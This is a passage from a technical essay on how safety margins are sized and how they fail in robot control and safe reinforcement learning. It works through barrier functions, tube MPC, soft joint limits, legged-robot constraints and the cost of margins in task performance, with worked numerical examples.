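At v = 1 m/s with a 20 ms delay, the second term is 2 cm for any α. In the cart example, raising α from 10 to 20 would shrink the whole margin only from 2.5 to 2.25 cm.

Robots with momentum need one more step, because their motors set the acceleration and cannot change the velocity at once. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, replace the position limit with a joint limit on position and speed. In its simplest form this is

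dh/dt + ζh ≥ 0,

where ζ is another rate per second. If the filter enforces this new condition with decay rate α and the model's acceleration is off by up to D_a, the condition can fail by D_a/α, and the distance by D_a/(αζ). An acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² with α = 5 and ζ = 2 per second therefore needs a margin of 5 cm.

### What the velocity error does in practice

Liu and colleagues prove a bound of the form GD/α on how far a robot can exceed a limit under their method, ATACOM. An ordinary filter corrects only unsafe commands, whereas ATACOM converts every policy output into a command that respects the limits. Near a limit, ATACOM shrinks the part of the motion directed towards that limit. If an error has already carried the robot over the limit, another term pulls it back at a fixed rate, which plays the role of α. Tightening each limit by the bound would provide a safety margin, but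 Liu and colleagues do not do this in their experiments.

One of their simulations shows how strongly ATACOM's success rate depends on D. A robot moving in two dimensions had to reach a target among ten obstacles that circled at up to half the robot's top speed. ATACOM succeeded in all 1,000 runs when it received the exact obstacle velocities, and in 93% when the velocities were estimated from noisy positions. When it treated the obstacles as stationary, it succeeded in 55%, though some of the failures may have been timeouts rather than collisions.

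Treating an obstacle as stationary makes D equal to its full speed. For an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s and α = 1 per second, the formula gives 50 cm of extra clearance. A velocity estimate accurate to 0.05 m/s cuts this to 5 cm.

Liu and colleagues tested a margin on speed in a second simulation, where a KUKA arm with seven joints played air hockey under 21 limits. Fourteen of these were on joint angles, and the rest were on where the hand and other parts of the arm could go. They gave ATACOM maximum joint speeds between 50% and 150% of the true maximum and trained five policies for each value. Assuming 80% of the true maximum gives a 20% safety margin.

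Policies with an understated speed generally broke fewer limits and hit the puck more slowly. With an overstated speed, ATACOM issued commands that the motors could not follow, so the arm moved differently from what ATACOM had calculated and broke limits. A margin on speed can therefore protect a limit on position, much as the input margin does in tube-based MPC. Even with the correct speed, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation, which the researchers attribute mainly to the control rate of 50 commands a second and to imperfect tracking.

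The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on a real KUKA arm. After 3,000 more episodes of learning on the arm, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%. The largest constraint violation in evaluations during this training stayed close to zero.

The arm could stay within its limits while failing the task because the limits and the task depend on different parts of the model. Scoring requires a precise hit and a good prediction of how the puck slides. The limits concern only the arm's geometry, which the joint sensors measure directly, and ATACOM corrects the motion 50 times a second. The result provides little evidence about force limits or about robots that can fall.

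### Soft joint limits

The software framework ros2_control, which runs many research and industrial robots, has a built-in version of the barrier margin. The robot's description file can give each joint a soft limit slightly inside the hard one, and a gain called k_position. The joint's speed toward the soft limit can't exceed k_position times the remaining distance. This is the tightened barrier condition, with k_position as α and the distance between the two limits as m.

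An engineer can therefore check an existing soft limit by multiplying the gain by the distance between the soft and hard limits, which gives the velocity error the joint can tolerate. If the gain is 20 per second and the soft limit is 0.07 rad inside the hard one, then, ignoring delay, the joint stays within the hard limit as long as its velocity error is below 20 × 0.07 = 1.4 rad/s.

Training software uses the same name for a weaker kind of limit. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.assets.articulation.articulation_cfg* defines a setting that scales each joint's range to create a "safety region" inside the simulated limits. The physics engine does not enforce this region, so the joint can still move outside it. The setting has an effect only if the developer writes a penalty or a stopping rule that uses it. The default value of 1.0 leaves no margin.

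LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework based on the widely used legged_gym, has similar settings for joint position, speed and torque. Its *legged_robot_config.py* sets the position limit as a fraction of the range in the robot's description file and penalises positions beyond that limit. All three settings again default to 1. A policy can still exceed a limit if doing so earns more reward than the penalty removes.

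Developers who want a margin tend to pick a round number. A sample configuration from ADVRHumanoids for a robot control library uses 90% of each joint's range, and in quadruped trials, As and colleagues counted a cost beyond 75% of the joint limit. A fixed percentage is easy to apply to every joint, but it makes the margin depend on the joint's range, which is unrelated to the size of the model error.

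Suppose two joints both stray up to 0.03 rad from their simulated angles, and one has a range of 2 rad and the other a range of 0.5 rad. Multiplying both ranges by 0.9 leaves a margin of 0.10 rad at each end of the wide range, over three times the error, but only 0.025 rad at each end of the narrow one, which is too little. Factors of 0.97 for the wide range and 0.88 for the narrow one would leave margins of exactly 0.03 rad.

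### A displacement limit in place of a force limit

In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026) tightened a distance limit because their simulator lacked a part. Two UR5e robot arms had to lift an industrial component by its handles. If the distance between the grippers changes during the lift, they squeeze or pull the component, so training ended an episode as soon as that distance had changed by more than 2 cm. This kept the force below 30 N in simulation.

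The real grippers sit on a coupler that the simulated ones lack, so a policy that was gentle in simulation could squeeze too hard on hardware. The researchers thought training a new policy from scratch would be inefficient, so they continued training the existing one for another 200,000 steps with the limit reduced from 2 cm to 1.5 cm and to 1 cm, which gives margins of 0.5 cm and 1 cm.

Luo and colleagues then tested two controllers on the real arms, one that commanded both arms together and one in which each arm acted on its own. Both lifted the component in about 24 seconds without squeezing or tearing it. The researchers do not state whether the deployed policies had trained with the 1.5 cm limit or the 1 cm limit.

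Neither margin came from a measurement. By the Lr rule, with L = 1, the margin should equal the largest error that the coupler causes in the distance between the grippers. For example, if the coupler moves each gripper 20 mm further out, tilting a wrist by 0.3 rad shifts the gripper's tip by an extra 20 × sin 0.3 ≈ 6 mm. If the two wrists tilt in opposite directions, the distance is off by 12 mm, which is more than either margin covers. The coupler's dimensions and the logged wrist angles would have been enough to calculate the right margin in a few minutes.

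Inferring force from displacement is uncertain too. If force grew in proportion to displacement, tightening the limit from 2 cm to 1 cm would halve the simulated maximum force to 15 N, but real handles may be stiffer than simulated ones. Luo and colleagues report no forces from the hardware and no trial with the original 2 cm limit. They also smoothed the policy's four commands a second into 20 and discarded any command that jumped too far from the previous one. The successful lifts therefore can't show how much the tighter limit contributed.

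### Limits on legged robots

A walking robot must obey dozens of limits at once, and stopping an episode at every violation may leave it unable to learn. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) found this with Solo-12, a small quadruped with more than 60 constraint terms. An earlier training method that cuts off all future reward after any violation earned no reward.

Their own method cuts off only a part. When the robot exceeds a limit, training multiplies its present and future reward by 1 − q, where

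q = p × min(excess / largest recent excess, 1).

If the robot exceeds several limits at once, only the largest q counts. For collisions and foot forces, p is 1. For the remaining limits, including torque, joint speed and acceleration, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When p is 0.25, a torque excess half as large as the largest recent one reduces the reward by 12.5%.

This gradual loss is especially useful with tightened limits. When the model errs, the real robot may enter the zone between the tightened limit and the true one, and the policy must bring it back. A policy isn't trained to do this if all its training episodes end at the tightened limit, as in the gripper study.

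In simulation on flat ground, the policies exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a competing method, and also earned more reward. At 50 commands a second, 0.5% is one command every four seconds. A torque margin for such a policy has to cover these violations as well as the model error.

The policies went straight from simulation to the real Solo-12, which climbed stairs and a high platform. The low-level controller used low gains so that the legs would yield on impact. Under the Lr rule, softer legs have a smaller L for the foot force, so the same position error requires a smaller margin.

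The approach carries over to other robots. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) reports tests in simulation and on hardware with robots including six quadrupeds and one biped. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues used the gradual method for Bolt, an armless biped whose feet each touch the ground at a single point. They limited foot force, torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, and randomly varied the simulator's physics.

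Those limits were not enough by themselves. Without an accurate model of joint friction, Bolt collapsed as soon as it started on hardware, and motor delay mattered almost as much. For a robot like Bolt, no value of r makes a margin on torque or foot force useful until the model is good enough to keep the robot standing.

A better motor model can also replace a fixed torque limit. An electric motor delivers less torque the faster it turns, so *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023) uses a motor model to set linear inequalities on torque and speed, and clips the simulated torque to the region they allow. Suppose a motor can deliver 20 N·m at standstill and loses 1 N·m for every rad/s. At 15 rad/s it can deliver 5 N·m. A constant limit that is accurate at that speed would rule out three quarters of the torque available at standstill.

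Only tests on the robot can show whether a training limit was strict enough. In their Go1 trials, As and colleagues counted violations of the same joint threshold in simulation and on hardware. Roux and colleagues estimate the force under each of Bolt's feet from the robot's equations of motion, as a measure of long-term wear. A developer could compare such estimates with the force limit used in training.

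The same records can set the margin. For each run, the developer notes how far the real peak torque exceeded the peak in a matching simulated run. The counting formula of Akella and colleagues gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will stay within the largest excess found in 59 independent runs. If that excess is 0.3 N·m, the training limit should be 0.3 N·m below the true one. Retraining against the new limit changes the gait, so the developer has to repeat the measurement with the new policy.

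## When does a margin fail?

Retraining is one of several things that can make a correct margin wrong. Researchers have published few hardware trials in which a tightened controller broke its limit. The clearest comes from As and colleagues, whose race car exceeded its real cost limit even after they tightened the limit in simulation. The shortage of such reports is only weak evidence that margins hold, because hardware tests are short. A robot that fails in one run out of 20 still has about a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. Most of the evidence on failures therefore comes from simulation.

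### A disturbance bound that is too small

If the cart's model is off by up to 0.03 m per step instead of the assumed 0.02 m, the tube grows from 0.04 m to 0.03/(1 − 0.5) = 0.06 m. The planner still lets the cart go as far as 0.96 m, so the real cart can reach 1.02 m, 0.02 m beyond the limit.

In this example, if the disturbance bound is too small, the tube is too small by twice as much, because 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The multiplier is larger when feedback corrects errors more slowly. The test system in *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) removes only about 11% of its error per step, so by the same formula each extra millimetre of disturbance adds about 9 mm to the tube.

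The figure of 0.06 m also assumes that the motors can make the correction. The planner reserved 0.02 m per step of the motors' range for corrections, but an error of 0.06 m requires a correction of 0.03 m. If the plan already uses its full share of the range in the same direction, the motors can correct by only 0.02 m per step. Each further disturbance of 0.03 m then adds 0.01 m to the error, which has no upper bound while this lasts.

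A planner with growing margins, which starts every plan from the measured position, does better at first. It aims for at most 0.98 m at the next step, so the worst disturbance takes the cart to 1.01 m. But the next plan has to start beyond the limit, and the proof of recursive feasibility no longer applies.

*Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026) simulated a spacecraft approaching another one in orbit around Mars. The planner ignored the planet's equatorial bulge, and the spacecraft still broke no limit. The bulge pulls on both spacecraft almost equally, and Iskender estimates that it changes their relative position, which the planner controls, by only about 0.02 m per step. The error that mattered was therefore probably well inside the assumed bound of 20 m. The bulge shifted the target's own orbit by up to 154 m per step, 7.7 times the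 bound, but this probably doesn't show that a tube can survive an error that large.

An engineer can guard against setting a bound too low by overestimating it, which keeps the guarantee valid but widens every margin. Engineers also commonly tune the margin by hand. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* attributes the success of some earlier experiments on a real robot to a well-tuned distance from the obstacles. Such a margin works under the test conditions, but engineers can't tell from it how much more wind or wheel slip the robot could tolerate.

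The robot can also check the bound as it moves by comparing each measured step with its prediction. The first disturbance of 0.03 m brings the cart's total error to 0.03 m, which is still inside the tube. A second one in the same direction raises the error to 0.045 m and takes the cart past the wall. An alarm at the first disturbance would therefore give the controller one step to slow down or stop.

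*Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) presents a controller that adjusts the margin automatically. It enlarges the assumed disturbance set after a violation and shrinks it otherwise. If violations become too frequent, it switches to the largest set the designer considers possible. This keeps the average rate of violations below a chosen level, provided the largest set is large enough. But the controller needs violations to learn, so the method is better suited to controlling room temperature, where a violation may only make the room slightly too warm, than to controlling a robot arm next to a person.

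### Errors sampled under different behaviour

An error bound that holds for the sampled data may not hold when the robot does its job. Akella and colleagues sampled errors at random positions and under random commands, so their guarantee covers only situations drawn that way. Their deployed controllers chose commands in response to obstacles, which produces a different mix of situations.

How often a bound fails in deployment depends on how much the mix of situations differs from the mix that was sampled. Let ε be the share of sampled errors that exceed the bound, and suppose the deployed policy visits no situation more than k times as often as the sampling procedure did. Then at most a share kε of the errors in deployment exceed the bound. For example, sharp turns next to obstacles might make up 1% of the samples but 20% of the steps in deployment, so k = 20. If all the large errors happen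 in such turns, a bound that failed in 0.5% of samples fails in 10% of deployed steps.

Training can make this worse, because a policy may exploit simulator errors that random commands rarely reveal.

Akella and colleagues assume that a suitable sampling procedure exists and expect much future work to focus on designing one. The direct approach is to sample the errors while the robot runs the policy it will use. This means running the policy before its margin is known, so the first trials need low speeds or a generous provisional margin. If the new errors exceed the old bound, the developer has to retrain with a larger margin and measure again. The developer can stop once the measured errors stay within the bound used to train the policy being tested.

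### A bound per step over a long run

A bound that is correct for single steps can still be too weak for a whole run. If a bound covers 99.5% of single-step errors and the errors are independent, the chance that it holds for 100 steps in a row is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. For the wheeled robots that Akella and colleagues tested, 100 steps take 3.3 seconds. Over 30 seconds, the chance falls to about 1%.

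An error can exceed the bound without making the robot break the limit, though. All 40 runs on these robots succeeded. If every oversized error had caused a collision, the chance of all 40 succeeding would have been about two in a billion, even if each run had lasted only 100 steps.

For example, suppose the cart's plan stays at the tightened limit of 0.96 m, and a disturbance of 0.03 m pushes it toward the wall. The cart ends up at 0.96 + 0.5e + 0.03 m, where e is its error before the disturbance. This exceeds the 1.00 m limit only if e is larger than 0.02 m. If the ordinary disturbances are independent and evenly spread between −0.02 and 0.02 m, e is that large in about 7% of steps. Half of the oversized disturbances push the cart away from the wall. So the cart breaks the limit in fewer than 2% of 100-step runs, although 39% of these runs contain an oversized disturbance. A plan that stays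 further from the wall breaks the limit even less often.

The calculation is less reassuring if oversized errors come in groups. A wet patch on the floor might cause ten in a row. Fewer runs would then contain an oversized error, but in those runs the errors would add up, and the cart could come close to the full 0.06 m.

The simulated runs in which Akella and colleagues test their controllers do not cover this case, because no simulated disturbance exceeds the measured bound.

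A developer who wants the bound to hold for all 100 steps with 95% probability needs it to cover 99.95% of single-step errors. By the scenario formula, this takes about 5,840 independent samples, ten times as many as for 99.5%. The developer can instead record the largest error in each of 59 runs. This takes about the same amount of data, 5,900 steps, but only the runs have to be independent, not the steps within them.

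### An average error without its spread

A margin can fail because of randomness even when the model is right on average. Suppose the cart stops at 0.96 m on average, as planned, but the stopping point varies with a standard deviation of 2.3 cm. The cart then hits the wall at 1.00 m in about 4% of runs.

Sangeerth and colleagues observed a similar rate with a TurtleBot in the Gazebo simulator. They used a controller from their earlier work, which had measured the gap between model and simulator as if the simulator always gave the same result, although Gazebo adds random sensor and actuator errors. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting position.

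With the new gap function, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision, which puts the success rate from that starting position at 99.7% or more at 95% confidence. The treatment of randomness may not explain this result. The new function still bounds only the average next state, so its guarantee still doesn't cover random deviations from that average. It also allows for an error of 0.112 m in a step during which the robot can move at most 0.01 m. A margin based on such a large error may have kept the robot away from the obstacles regardless of how it was derived.

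The second test, with a simulated pendulum, is inconclusive. The old controller let the pendulum leave its safe set and the new one kept it inside, but the published result for the new controller is an average of 1,000 runs. An average can stay inside the safe set while many individual runs leave it.

A margin meant to hold on individual runs has to be computed from individual errors. The conformal and scenario bounds already are, because they rank individual errors without averaging them first. The same is true of the backoffs of Petsagkourakis and colleagues, which start from a high percentile of the simulated runs.

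### Simulators that share an omission

SPiDR's penalty depends on how much the randomized simulators' predictions differ, so it can miss an effect that all of the simulators leave out. In the earlier example, four simulators predicted that a gently braking cart would be within 1 cm of 0.50 m. Suppose the real floor slopes and the cart ends up at 0.55 m. None of the simulators includes a slope, so the penalty is the same as before. The grippers in the study by Luo and colleagues had the same problem, because no random choice of friction or mass could have produced the missing coupler.

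There is good evidence that the penalty can protect against some omissions. As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six tasks in which the test simulator differed from all the training simulators. The test varied the pole's length for a cart that swings up a pole, and the friction and torso density for a running quadruped, all of which training had kept fixed. For the race car, the test simulator included tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics, which the training simulators lacked. SPiDR met the cost limit on all six tasks.

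As in the trials on the real car, the penalty probably helps because it discourages fast, forceful movements, which magnify many kinds of error at once. This protection disappears when a modeling error affects gentle movements just as much, as would happen with a sloping floor, an obstacle 3 cm closer than in the model, or a sensor with a constant offset.

A few measurements on the real robot can reveal an effect that all the simulators leave out. If the robot behaved like one more randomly chosen simulator, a measured value would fall outside the range of 32 simulated predictions only about 6% of the time (2 in 33). If the measurements keep falling outside the range on the same side, either the simulators are missing an effect or their parameters vary too little. The developer can then add the missing effect, or correct the predictions by the average difference and set a margin for the remaining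 error.

### A low-level controller that tracks poorly

Many policies send commands to a low-level controller rather than directly to the motors. For example, a quadrotor policy might choose a tilt angle and rely on a faster controller to reach it. To save computation, developers often train such a policy in a simplified simulator where the quadrotor reaches the commanded angle instantly. A margin based on this simulator does not account for the time the real quadrotor takes to tilt.

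Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, work out how much safety this can cost. Their policy meets a limit δ on the expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified simulator. On the full system, the probability of staying in the safe set for the whole run is at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

Here e₀ is the tracking error at the start, and D is the total change in the policy's commanded angle during the run. The low-level controller determines α, the share of the tracking error that remains after one step, and β, the share of each change in the command that becomes tracking error. L limits how much a tracking error can change the probabilities of the next position. The proof adds up these changes in probability over all the steps.

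To illustrate with invented numbers, let e₀ = 0, D = 2 rad, β = 0.5, α = 0.8 and L = 0.01 per radian. The last term is then 0.01 × 1/0.2 = 0.05, so a developer who wants 90% safety on the full system has to train with δ = 0.05 instead of 0.10. Rabiei and colleagues suggest tightening the limit this way but do not test it. With a slower controller, α = 0.9, the last term doubles to 0.10, and no training limit is strict enough.

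Rabiei and colleagues varied the low-level controller and kept the policy the same. A simulated quadrotor moved in a vertical plane toward a target exactly on the boundary of the safe set, so any overshoot was a violation. The policy received position and velocity but not the tilt angle, so it could not detect when the low-level controller lagged. They tested natural frequencies from 2 to 12 rad/s, which set how fast the controller responds, and damping ratios from 0.2 to 1.0, which set how quickly oscillations die out. In a textbook system of this type, the response to a sudden command overshoots by about 53% with a damping ratio of 0.2 and by about 9% with 0.6.

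Each combination was run from 100 starting points. Violations occurred only where the natural frequency was at most 5 rad/s and the damping ratio at most 0.6, which is also where the tracking error was largest. For each of the other combinations, 100 runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence.

The result supports the link between tracking and safety, but it does not test the formula. The simulated quadrotor has no random disturbances, so any tracking error, however small, is certain to change the next position. The total variation distance is then 1, so no finite L exists. The formula can give a useful number only for a system with enough randomness that a small tracking error only slightly changes the distribution of the next position.

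An engineer can convert the tracking error directly into a margin on distance. Near hover, a tilt error of 0.05 rad changes the horizontal acceleration by about 9.81 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5 m/s². The barrier formula for robots with momentum gave a margin of 5 cm for an acceleration error of that size. Improving the low-level controller or limiting how fast the policy can change its command reduces the tracking error.

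### No room for the margin

Enlarging a margin that is too small can leave the robot without any valid plan. Suppose the cart has to drive through a corridor with 0.05 m of clearance on each side, and the tube applies to its sideways position. With a margin of 0.04 m, the planner can still choose any line within 0.01 m of the centre. With a margin of 0.06 m, the tightened set is empty, because the cart would have to stay at least 0.01 m to the right of the centre line to avoid the left wall and at least 0.01 m to the left of it to avoid the right wall.

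Many planners avoid this dead end with slack variables, which let the planner exceed a limit at a price. The tightened limit becomes

g(z) + m ≤ σ, with σ ≥ 0,

and the optimiser pays ρσ² for the excess σ. In the corridor it chooses the centre line with σ = 0.01 m. The software reports that it has found an optimal plan, and the cart drives on. But the cart has only 0.05 m of clearance and may stray by 0.06 m, so it can hit the wall although the planner never reported a problem.

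The squared penalty also has little effect on small excesses. With ρ = 10,000, an excess of 1 cm adds 1 to the objective, while an excess of 1 mm adds only 0.01. The optimiser may therefore give up a little of the margin even when it could have kept all of it. A penalty proportional to σ avoids this if it is steep enough, because the optimiser then uses slack only when it cannot keep the full margin.

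Slack can also make a test look like evidence of safety when it is not. In a simulated test by Fici and colleagues, a balancing robot recovered from 58.48% of its starting states. They drew the starting speeds and tilts from ranges twice as wide as the robot's limits allowed. If the starts were evenly spread, only about a quarter were within both limits, so more than half of the successful runs must have begun with a violation. The test measures how well the controller recovers the robot's balance, as the researchers intended, but not whether the robot respects its limits.

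Iskender, by contrast, gave the tightened limits no slack. When the spacecraft's planner found no valid plan, it switched to a simple feedback law and recorded the event. In 300 trials with a disturbance bound of 20 m per step, 95% ended close to the target without breaking any limit. The trials left out the terminal set that recursive feasibility requires, which may explain some of the other 5%.

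Raising the disturbance bound to 50 m and the thrust error from 5% to 10% widened the margins to about 30% of the corridor. The planner then failed to find a plan at nine or ten steps per trial, and only 3% of trials succeeded. The feedback law ignores the limits, and in the median trial the spacecraft exceeded one of them by 1,960 m. A planner with fixed, hand-picked margins exceeded its limits by only 0.5 m in the median trial, although it never completed a trial without a violation. The tightened planner's failure was visible, but the robot's behavior after such a failure matters more than the warning.

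The shape of the margin affects whether the planner can find a plan. In a smaller comparison of 30 trials under the same harsh conditions, Iskender's planner failed to find a plan at about 32 steps per trial with a constant margin, compared with about nine with a growing one.

Before the robot moves, an engineer can check whether the narrowest place it must pass through leaves room for the margin. During operation, the software should log every use of slack and cap the slack σ at the margin m, so that the plan stays within the true limits. If no such plan exists, the robot needs a fallback that respects those limits, such as stopping before it enters the corridor.

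### Rare, severe events within the average

The last kind of failure can happen even when the model is accurate, because a limit on average cost still allows rare episodes that far exceed it. Tightening the limit makes such episodes rarer but no less severe. If every step of a 1,000-step episode is a violation, an average limit of 25 violations per episode allows one such episode in 40, and a limit of 10 allows one in 100.

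A cost of 0 or 1 adds to the problem because it treats all violations alike. A robot that hits a wall at 2 m/s has 400 times the kinetic energy it would have at 0.1 m/s, yet both collisions are assigned a cost of 1. A cost equal to the kinetic energy, as in the race car trials, avoids this.

Some training methods apply the cost limit to each episode separately. SauteRL keeps a running total of the cost and penalises the policy as soon as the total exceeds the limit, so low-cost episodes cannot offset high-cost ones. On a simulated pole-balancing task, As and colleagues combined it with plain domain randomization, and the policy still broke the cost limit when the test dynamics differed from those in training. With a large enough SPiDR penalty, the policy stayed within the limit. A developer worried about rare accidents therefore needs both a per-episode limit and a margin for model error.

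## How much task performance does a margin cost?

A very large margin would prevent many of these failures, but the robot might then drive slowly, stop short of its goal or find no plan for a task it could do safely. A theorem about CMDPs bounds how much reward is lost when the limit is on expected cost. When the limit is on distance or speed, a developer can often use the physics of the task to calculate the loss.

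### Each unit of margin costs at least as much as the last

Let J*(d) be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn while its expected cost stays at or below d. A margin m lowers the limit to d − m, so it costs J*(d) − J*(d − m) in reward. For example, suppose J*(d) = 20√d and the true limit is 25:

| Margin | Limit used in training | Best reward | Cost of the last 5 units of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
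| 0 | 25 | 100 | – |
| 5 | 20 | 89.4 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 15 | 77.5 | 12.0 |
| 15 | 10 | 63.2 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 44.7 | 18.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 44.7 |

The square root is invented, but the pattern in the last column is general. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best reward is always a concave function of the limit, so each further unit of margin reduces the best reward by at least as much as the one before.

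To see why, suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the best policies for limits of 10 and 20. Its average cost is at most 15, and its average reward is halfway between 63.2 and 89.4, or 76.3. The best policy for a limit of 15 must earn at least that much, and in the table it earns 77.5. The proof uses the occupation measure, a record of how often a policy visits each state and gives each command, with later steps counting less. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and Paternain and colleagues use the fact that a single policy can reproduce any mixture of two such records without a coin toss.

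The slope of the curve is the Lagrange multiplier ν, the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. It appears in the expression

J(π) − ν(C(π) − d),

which subtracts ν from the reward for every unit of cost above the limit and adds ν for every unit below it. If rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit, there is a price ν(d) at which the best value of this expression, over all policies, is exactly J*(d).

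Now lower the limit by m and keep the same price. The expression falls by ν(d)m for every policy, so its best value is now J*(d) − ν(d)m. A policy that meets the lower limit has nothing subtracted from its reward, so its reward cannot exceed that value. This gives a lower bound on the loss. Repeating the argument with the two limits swapped gives an upper bound:

ν(d) m ≤ J*(d) − J*(d − m) ≤ ν(d − m) m.

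In the example, the slope is 2 at a limit of 25 and about 2.24 at a limit of 20. A margin of 5 therefore reduces the reward by between 10 and 11.2 units, and the actual reduction is 10.6.

The upper bound needs the slope at the tightened limit, which a developer usually learns only by training there. A cruder bound needs just one cautious policy with a known reward J₀ and a known cost c₀, no higher than d − m. Mixing it with the best policy for the original limit shows that the loss is at most

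m/(d − c₀) × (J*(d) − J₀).

If the robot can stand still, earning no reward and incurring no constraint cost, a margin of 5 on a cost limit of 25 reduces the achievable reward by at most a fifth.

Some training algorithms estimate ν as a by-product. The primal-dual method, which As and colleagues used for the Go1 quadruped, updates it with the rule

ν ← max(0, ν + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. If training settles down, the final value is an estimate of the slope. Another of their algorithms, CRPO, has no such price, because it switches between raising the reward and lowering the cost. A developer who uses CRPO has to train at a second limit to estimate the slope.

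When the limit does not bind, ν is zero and a small margin may not reduce task performance. The bounds describe the best possible policies, but a training algorithm may stop at a worse one, so the measured performance loss can fall outside the bounds.

Margins on the state need not follow this pattern. In the earlier corridor example, a margin of 0.04 m has little effect on the cart's performance, but a margin of 0.06 m may force it to take a long detour.

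### What a margin does to braking speed

A cart that can brake at 2 m/s² and has 1 m of clearance can drive at up to √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2.00 m/s. With a margin of m metres, it has to stop within 1 − m metres, so its top speed is

v = 2√(1 − m).

A margin of 0.04 m, the size of the cart's tube, lowers the top speed by 2% to 1.96 m/s, and a margin of 0.5 m lowers it by 29% to 1.41 m/s. Each added centimetre of margin lowers the top speed by 1 cm/s at first, by 1.4 cm/s when the margin is 0.5 m, and by 3.2 cm/s when it is 0.9 m.

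The loss of speed depends on the ratio of margin to clearance. When the margin takes up a small percentage of the clearance, the top speed falls by about half that percentage. With 10 m of clearance, a margin of 0.5 m lowers the top speed by 2.5%. A margin that would make a warehouse robot move very slowly through a doorway may barely slow it in a wide aisle.

A tube also reserves part of the motors' range for corrections, a tenth in the earlier cart example. If the planner can use only 1.8 m/s² of braking, the top speed with a 0.04 m margin drops from 1.96 to 1.86 m/s. This reduction is more than twice the one caused by the 0.04 m margin itself.

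### Half a metre on a real quadrotor

In *Robust Feedback Motion Planning via Contraction Theory* (2023), Singh, Landry and colleagues used a margin of 52 cm in their quadrotor planner, which they calculated from measured air drag. Benders and colleagues later described the half-metre margins in this experiment as rules of thumb, which differs from the original paper's account.

Their quadrotor model left out drag, so they treated drag as the disturbance. From two calibration flights, they estimated that drag slows the quadrotor by about 0.3 m/s² for every 1 m/s of speed. In their simulations, a disturbance of 0.1 m/s² gave a tube with a radius of 8.8 cm. The radius grows in proportion to the disturbance, so the largest drag they expected on the obstacle course, 0.59 m/s², gives a radius of 52 cm. They added 27 cm for the size of the quadrotor.

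In this experiment, flying faster increases the drag, which widens the tube. Singh and colleagues first planned a path through gates and between poles, then slowed the whole flight until the tube fitted between the obstacles. This gave a top speed of 1.91 m/s. The tube widens by about 27 cm for each additional 1 m/s, so 10 cm more room on each side of the tightest gap would have allowed a top speed roughly 0.4 m/s higher.

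The quadrotor then flew two more laps along the same path at higher speeds, for which the tube no longer fitted:

| Lap | Top speed | Tube radius | Largest position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 m/s | 52 cm | 25.4 cm |
| 2 | 2.54 m/s | 68 cm | 30.2 cm |
| 3 | 3.81 m/s | 101 cm | 38.9 cm |

The quadrotor hit nothing on any of the three laps. Even on the fastest lap, its largest position error was smaller than the 52 cm that the planner had kept free for the slowest lap. These three laps suggest that the guarantee limited the quadrotor to half the speed at which it could fly the course.

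That may overstate how much the margin reduces performance. The experiment had only one lap at each speed, and by the counting formula, one success shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 5%. The tube also has to contain errors in velocity and tilt. On the first lap, the combined error in position, velocity and tilt reached 82% of its bound, compared with 49% for position alone. On the third lap, the combined error went well beyond the first lap's bound, although the position error did not. A badly timed disturbance, such as the turbulence the researchers noticed near a box on the course, could have turned such an error into a collision.

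The same paper's simulations include a margin that did not reduce task performance. The tube lowered the quadrotor's 60° pitch limit by about 7.5°, which reduces the maximum forward acceleration it can plan in level flight by a quarter. But the planned flight, with a top speed of 3.00 m/s, never pitched beyond about 21.5°.

### Racing near the limit of grip

Racing is a harder case, because a fast lap uses almost all the tyres' grip. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) tests a margin on lateral grip in a simulation of the Yas Marina circuit. The planner used the original tyre parameters, while the simulated car's tyre parameters differed from them by 5%, including a coefficient that sets the peak grip. The planner broke its limits in parts of the lap without tightening, but never with it. The margin was mostly large where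 the untightened planner had broken its limits and small elsewhere.

Withholding 5% of the grip for an entire lap, the most such a margin can do, lengthens the lap by at most 2.6%, or 2.3 seconds on a 90-second lap. This is because a car that follows the same line at 97.5% of its original speed everywhere has 95% of its original acceleration, assuming a flat track and no aerodynamic downforce. The actual loss should be smaller, since the margin shrinks on easy stretches and the engine, not the tyres, often limits the car on straights. If the tyres really do have 5% less grip, the car must lose most of that time even without the margin.

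A margin to the edge of the track reduces speed in another way, by forcing a tighter line. On a 10 m wide track, the widest arc through a right-angled corner with an inside radius of 20 m has a radius of about 54 m, ignoring the width of the car. Keeping 0.5 m away from both edges reduces the radius to about 51 m and the cornering speed by 2.7%.

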